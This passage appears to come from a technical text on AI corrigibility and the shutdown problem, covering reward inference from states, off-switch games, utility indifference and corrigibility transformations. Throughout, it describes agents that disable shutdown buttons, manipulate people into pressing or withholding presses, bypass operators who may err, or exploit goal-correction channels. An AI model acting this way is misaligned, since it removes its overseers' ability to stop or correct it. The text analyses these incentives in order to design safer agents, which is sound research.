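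Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, makes this exact. It describes Alice's preferences by a list of weights θ on features of the state, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that she usually chose actions that suited those weights. The probability of the observed state s₀ is then a sum over everything she might have done before:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

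The algorithm looks for the reward weights θ that make the state s₀ most probable, allowing for a prior on those weights. The robot then maximises the resulting reward plus a multiple of the reward the operator stated.

In small test environments, this method worked where penalties for change did not. One robot found two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples there, and kept harvesting although the stated reward was zero. Another used a battery to keep a toy train running, while agents penalized for change or lost reachability let it stop. Krakovna and colleagues had expected the method to interfere with other processes because it starts from the initial state. But the agent left the moving train alone because the train's changing position didn't help explain that state. An agent with a simple penalty on changed features immediately broke the train to keep it in place.

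The method failed when a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she did, and the robot walked through it. When the robot wasn't given Alice's starting position, it also considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it then avoided the vase. Having less information about the past helped in this case, but it can't be relied on to help in general.

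Shah and colleagues give a more general example of the same gap. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so an agent that infers preferences from the results of human effort won't infer this one. The method also needs an estimate of how long people have been acting. If the estimate is too short, the robot learns little. If it is too long, the robot can still infer what to leave alone, but it may miss the tasks people want done. For example, if it assumes that someone took a hundred steps to collect two apples, it may infer that the person doesn't much want apples.

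The original algorithm requires known dynamics and hand-chosen features, so it can't infer anything about vases if the designer leaves them out of the features. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) relaxed both requirements in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* by learning the features and a model that runs backwards in time. From a single state, their agent reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator. This is a step towards realistic settings, but inferring how a simulated body was moving is easier than inferring what a building's staff care about.

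Even a correctly inferred reward can conflict with the instruction, because it usually favours leaving things as they are and the operator has asked for a change. Adding it to the reward for the stated goal only sets a fixed trade-off between the two. If the robot can reach the desk only by moving a display that somebody arranged with care, no weight chosen in advance is likely to be right for every display. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might do better to point out the conflict and ask.

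## Uncertain goals and the operator's corrections

If a courier robot breaks one of three vases, an operator who sees it fall can stop the robot or reroute it before it breaks the other two. But if the specification requires the robot to reach the desk despite all disturbances, anyone who tries to hold it back counts as another disturbance to overcome.

### Corrections as disturbances

Suppose the operator sees the cart heading for the vase at x = 3 and pushes it back by ten centimetres at every step. A cart that starts at 10 is in its goal set from step 8 onward for every sequence of disturbances with |w| ≤ 0.1, and these pushes are one such sequence. The robustness proof therefore also shows that nobody limited to such pushes can keep the cart from its goal. Raising the bound makes the cart more reliable in a draught but also harder to correct by hand.

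If the operator can cut the power and the designer also counts this as a disturbance, no policy can guarantee that the agent reaches its goal. Letting the agent disable the switch would restore the guarantee, but the operator does not want the agent to be able to do that.

Robot arms that work beside people commonly treat corrections as disturbances. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe how standard controllers let a person push the arm aside but return it to its planned behaviour as soon as the person lets go. Their alternative treats the push as evidence about what the person wants. The robot assumes that the person's reward is

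θ·φ − λ‖u_h‖²

where φ lists features of the task, such as a cup's height above the table, θ holds their unknown weights, and u_h is the force the person applies. Since people would rather not push, a push suggests that the robot has some weight wrong. It updates its estimate of θ and replans the rest of the task.

Ten people tested this on a robot arm that carried a cup at a tilt, too high, or over a laptop. The learning arm took less force and time to correct than one with a standard controller, and did the task better. Participants rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the standard controller, but did not find it more predictable. All ten had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them which path to teach, so the study provides little evidence of how well pushes express people's own wishes.

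A robot that learns from every push a person gives it also learns from inaccurate pushes. In a simulation, a person who meant to lower a cup the robot was holding tended to pull it towards their body as well. When the robot updated all its weights after each push, the person had to correct it in 5.24 time steps on average. Updating only one weight at a time reduced this to 3.56.

### Assuming that nobody intervenes

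The designer can instead add "nobody presses the stop button" to the assumptions A. The proof then works, but the specification requires nothing of the agent once somebody presses the button, so the agent doesn't even have to stop. Like the courier that blocked the office door, the agent can also meet the specification by making A false, here by provoking somebody into pressing the button.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a related design, in which the agent behaves as if it will never be shut down. Such an agent has no reason to disable its shutdown button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to avoid jobs that are dangerous to interrupt, such as carrying a heavy load upstairs.

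### Counting a stop as success

If the designer adds "stopped on command" to the goal set, obeying the button counts as success, but so does getting somebody to press it. If the courier can reach the desk with probability 0.95, but can get itself stopped with probability 0.99 by driving at a vase in front of a guard, a courier that maximises its probability of success will drive at the vase.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study this conflict as the shutdown problem. They look for a utility function under which an agent

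- shuts down if somebody presses the button,
- doesn't prevent the press,
- doesn't cause it,
- builds only agents that obey the button too, and
- otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

The simplest attempt keeps the ordinary utility when nobody presses the shutdown button and assigns a fixed value c to shutting down when somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that if c is too low, the agent will use resources to prevent the button from being pressed, and if c is too high, it will use resources to get the button pressed.

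For example, suppose a delivery is worth 10 and the probability that somebody presses the button is 0.3. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected value is 7 + 0.3c. It can instead give up 1 of the delivery's value to make sure that nobody presses the button, which is worth 9, or that somebody does, which is worth c. It therefore prevents the press if c is below about 6.7, causes it if c is above 10, and leaves the button alone in between. If manipulation reduces the delivery's value by only 0.1, the lower limit of this safe range rises to about 9.7. The range also moves during operation. If c is 8 and manipulation reduces the delivery's value by 1, the agent leaves the button alone at first, but it prevents the press if the delivery's value doubles.

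A technique called utility indifference adjusts the value of shutting down to compensate. For each first action a₁, it adds

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

to the shutdown utility U_S, where U_N is the ordinary utility. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't pay anything just to change the probability of a press. However, it also chooses its first action exactly as if nobody would press the button, and this has strange results.

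Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can also build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. It therefore prefers to build the arm, which shuts it down if the coin lands tails.

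Such an agent also won't make even a small sacrifice to ensure that the machines it controls obey the button. For example, a courier that took over the building's lift wouldn't spend a second adding a stop function to it. Soares and colleagues think counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem but consider this one harder, and they conclude that no known utility function meets all five requirements. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless defends building agents that seek shutdown, and argues that designers can overcome the objection that such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down.

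### The off-switch game

All these designs assume that the agent knows its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a human. It can act immediately for a payoff of U, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the human, so both receive the same payoff.

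Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

A human who knows U and always decides correctly allows the action only if it does no harm. In that case

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0) )

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

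Suppose a courier believes that moving a display out of its way is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Moving it immediately is worth 4 on average, and waiting for a human who decides correctly is worth 8, so Δ = 4. The courier has a reason to leave its switch alone because it would learn from a press that moving the display is a mistake.

If the human decides wrongly with probability q, waiting is worth 8 − 12q, which is better than acting only if q is below 1/3. If the courier is 99% sure that the value is 10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1q, so the courier should bypass a human who errs more than about 2% of the time. A completely certain robot should defer only to a human who never errs.

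When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of approval rises with the action's value, and a correction means the human overrules the robot's best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's choices carry little information, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

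If the operator presses the switch at random, independently of U, then π′ is zero and waiting never has an advantage. A designer who models the operator's presses as noise therefore removes the robot's incentive to preserve its switch.

Making the robot more uncertain about its goal gives it more reason to accept the operator's corrections but makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

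They also note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal treats being overridden as a loss. It likewise notes that uncertainty can reverse this only if the agent can't get the information elsewhere. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent may not value learning, or may not be certain to learn what people prefer.

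### What an assistance game can guarantee

The off-switch game is a small assistance game. In such games, the human and the agent share a payoff, but the agent is uncertain what the human wants and infers it from what the human does. If the agent's beliefs are correct, departing from the human's recommendations does no harm on average. This guarantee is about average payoff, so it doesn't ensure that the agent reaches a particular set or stops on command.

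Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that bypassing a perfectly rational human can be optimal when the agent knows something that the human doesn't. In their example, the human wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The agent knows only whether its code suits the old version or the new one. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

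| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the human's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of 1. If the agent runs old-version code immediately and waits only with new-version code, the average is 1.75. So an agent that serves the human perfectly sometimes gives her no chance to refuse. Garber and colleagues also find that giving the human more information, or giving the agent less, can make the agent defer less often.

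Much larger losses are possible if the agent's model is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's true value. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. This robot is uncertain about its goal, but because both values it considers possible are greater than 1, it takes the risky action whatever the human advises, even when that action is worth −50.

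Because of the error, the human loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can win in all the others. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it. If the robot has to obey that instruction automatically, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot finds a route that avoids the place where the instruction works. Carey argues that obedience to a stop command should depend on one small, verified module, not on the robot's entire model of human preferences being correct.

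### Separating the stop command from the goal

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives each safety criterion its own reward and ranks the rewards instead of adding them, so success at the task can't outweigh obedience to the off-switch. The paper bounds the probability of a violation when the agent makes only small errors in learning these rewards and in planning, a condition that Carey's flipped sign doesn't meet.

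Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from a gridworld in which an agent has to cross a tile that sometimes requests a shutdown. Left to itself, the agent refuses the requests. If refusing isn't allowed, it makes a detour to a button that disables them, and if accepting earns a reward, it triggers extra requests. Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse at no cost, but changes the reward for action a to

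(value of a under the original goal if the agent refuses requests) + δ if it accepts

where δ is a small bonus. Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, and the detour to the button is worth 9 either way. Under the new reward, going straight and accepting earns 10 + δ, which is the best option. The agent receives each reward as soon as it chooses and ignores all later ones, so it has no stake in keeping its goal. The method also seems to solve the coin problem, because an agent that refuses the shutdown still gets nothing on tails.

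Hudson proves that, until the first request, the agent performs as well as one with the original goal. The theorem assumes that the surroundings respond to the agent's actions, not to its goal, and that disabling the requests leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. In the gridworld test, the transformed agent usually behaved as intended, while the alternatives almost never did. In a fruit-picking test, a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well. Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do significant damage before anyone sends a request.

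In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so. A goal-reaching specification without a deadline makes an agent extremely patient. If disabling the shutdown button takes an hour and raises the probability of eventual arrival from 0.97 to 1, an agent that maximises this probability will spend the hour. With a 20-minute deadline, the agent no longer has time to do this, and a specification that requires only a 0.95 probability removes the reason to disable the button.

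Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog wants to eat what it has found in the street, but may still prefer to drop it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to stop when asked, either because it treats the request as evidence of danger or because it cares about respecting requests. This is a fair objection to the claim that shutdown must be difficult, but an operator would still need evidence that a particular agent has such preferences.

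Thorstad also examines a remedy, based on Thornley's work, that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. These agents choose at random how long to run and do as well as they can in that time. Suppose a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five, and the desk is five steps away. The agent is equally likely to choose either length, so it reaches the desk at most half the time. An operator who wants a 0.95 probability of arrival can't use this agent.

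### Several candidate goals

An operator's instruction often fits several goals. Suppose the cart's instruction could mean any of the intervals [0, 4], [3, 7] and [2, 5]. All three contain [3, 4], so a cart that stops at 3.5 satisfies the instruction whichever interval the operator meant. However, aiming for this narrower interval leaves less room for disturbances. With u = −0.5(x − 3.5), the cart's distance from its target eventually stays within twice the largest disturbance, so the cart is guaranteed to remain in [3, 4] only if disturbances are at most 0.25. If the designer knew that the goal was [3, 7], the cart could aim for 5 and tolerate disturbances of up to 1.

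Adding [6, 8] as a fourth candidate leaves no point that satisfies all of them. Let the four candidates, in the order given, have probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The best position then depends on the specification:

| What the specification asks for | Where the cart goes | Probability of meeting the real goal |
|---|---|---|
| The highest probability of success | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| The smallest distance from the goal in the worst case | 5 | 0.5 |
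| Ask whether the goal is [6, 8], then go | 3.5 or 6.5 | 1, if the answer is correct |

A cart at position 5 is never more than a metre from the real goal. Stopping there is a sensible compromise if getting close is almost as good as reaching the goal, but not if the intervals are rooms and the cart ends up against the wall between them.

Asking raises the probability of success by 0.2, so it is worthwhile if the harm from the interruption is less than a fifth of a delivery's value. If one answer in ten is wrong, the probability of success falls to 0.93, and asking raises it by only 0.13. When the operator is busy, the cart can wait at 5, which is only a metre from both [3, 4] and [6, 7], but the delay matters if there is a deadline.

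The worst-case specification assumes that the real goal is among the candidates, and the probability-weighted one also assumes that their probabilities are correct. Asking relies on a model of the person who answers. Suppose the cart assumes that 1% of answers are wrong, but the true figure is 30%. After hearing that the goal is [6, 8], it is 96% confident in that goal when it should be 37% confident. Proving that the cart reaches [6, 8] doesn't correct this overconfidence.

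Sometimes no answer is available because the operator hasn't decided. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for people who have several utility functions in mind and therefore can't rank some of the options. An agent may have to ask such people which compromise is acceptable instead of which goal is right.

### From an instruction to a formula

A proof needs a formal goal, so somebody has to translate the operator's words, for example into temporal logic. Suppose the operator tells the courier to "stay out of the hall until the guard leaves". The standard "until" in temporal logic requires the guard to leave eventually, so the courier fails if the guard stays. A weaker version allows the guard to stay forever, as long as the courier keeps out. A designer might prove that the courier satisfies either formula, but the standard one gives the courier a reason to make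 the guard leave.

Translation errors can easily account for most of the total risk. If a translator gets 5% of instructions wrong and the proof allows a 0.1% chance of failure, the designer can guarantee success on only 94.9% of instructions. Reducing the allowed chance of failure to 0.01% raises this to 94.99%, while halving the translation errors instead raises it to 97.4%.

Asking the operator to approve a formula won't help much if she can't read it. It is better to ask her about a situation that one candidate formula allows and another forbids, such as "If the guard never leaves, is it all right if I never enter the hall?" She can answer without knowing any logic, and her answer rules out one of the formulas. But this only works if the correct formula is among the candidates. If she also meant that the courier should keep quiet near the hall, her answer won't reveal it.

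### Goals that change after the proof

Even a correctly translated goal can become out of date. The existing proof may be enough to cover small changes. For example, the cart can follow a target that moves by at most ten centimetres per step by using u = −0.5(x − r), where r is the target's current position. The target's movement affects the cart's error exactly as a disturbance would, so the cart eventually stays within 20 centimetres of the target.

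When the operator suddenly changes the goal, the proof for the new goal must cover the agent's current position. Suppose the courier has gone through a one-way door on its way to the desk when the operator redirects it to a room on the side it just left. The proof for the desk was correct, and there may also be a proof for the room, but only for starting points before the door. A designer who expects such changes can require the courier to stay where it can still reach every likely destination for as long as the deadline allows.

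Changing the goal frequently can prevent an agent from reaching it, just as frequent switching between two policies can, so the guarantee must specify how long a goal has to stay unchanged.

An agent that accepts new goals also needs a rule about who may set them. Hudson warns that someone could use the channel for correcting an agent's goal to redirect the agent towards private interests. A visitor who can send the courier commands in the operator's name could take the parcel, and every theorem about reaching the goal would still hold.
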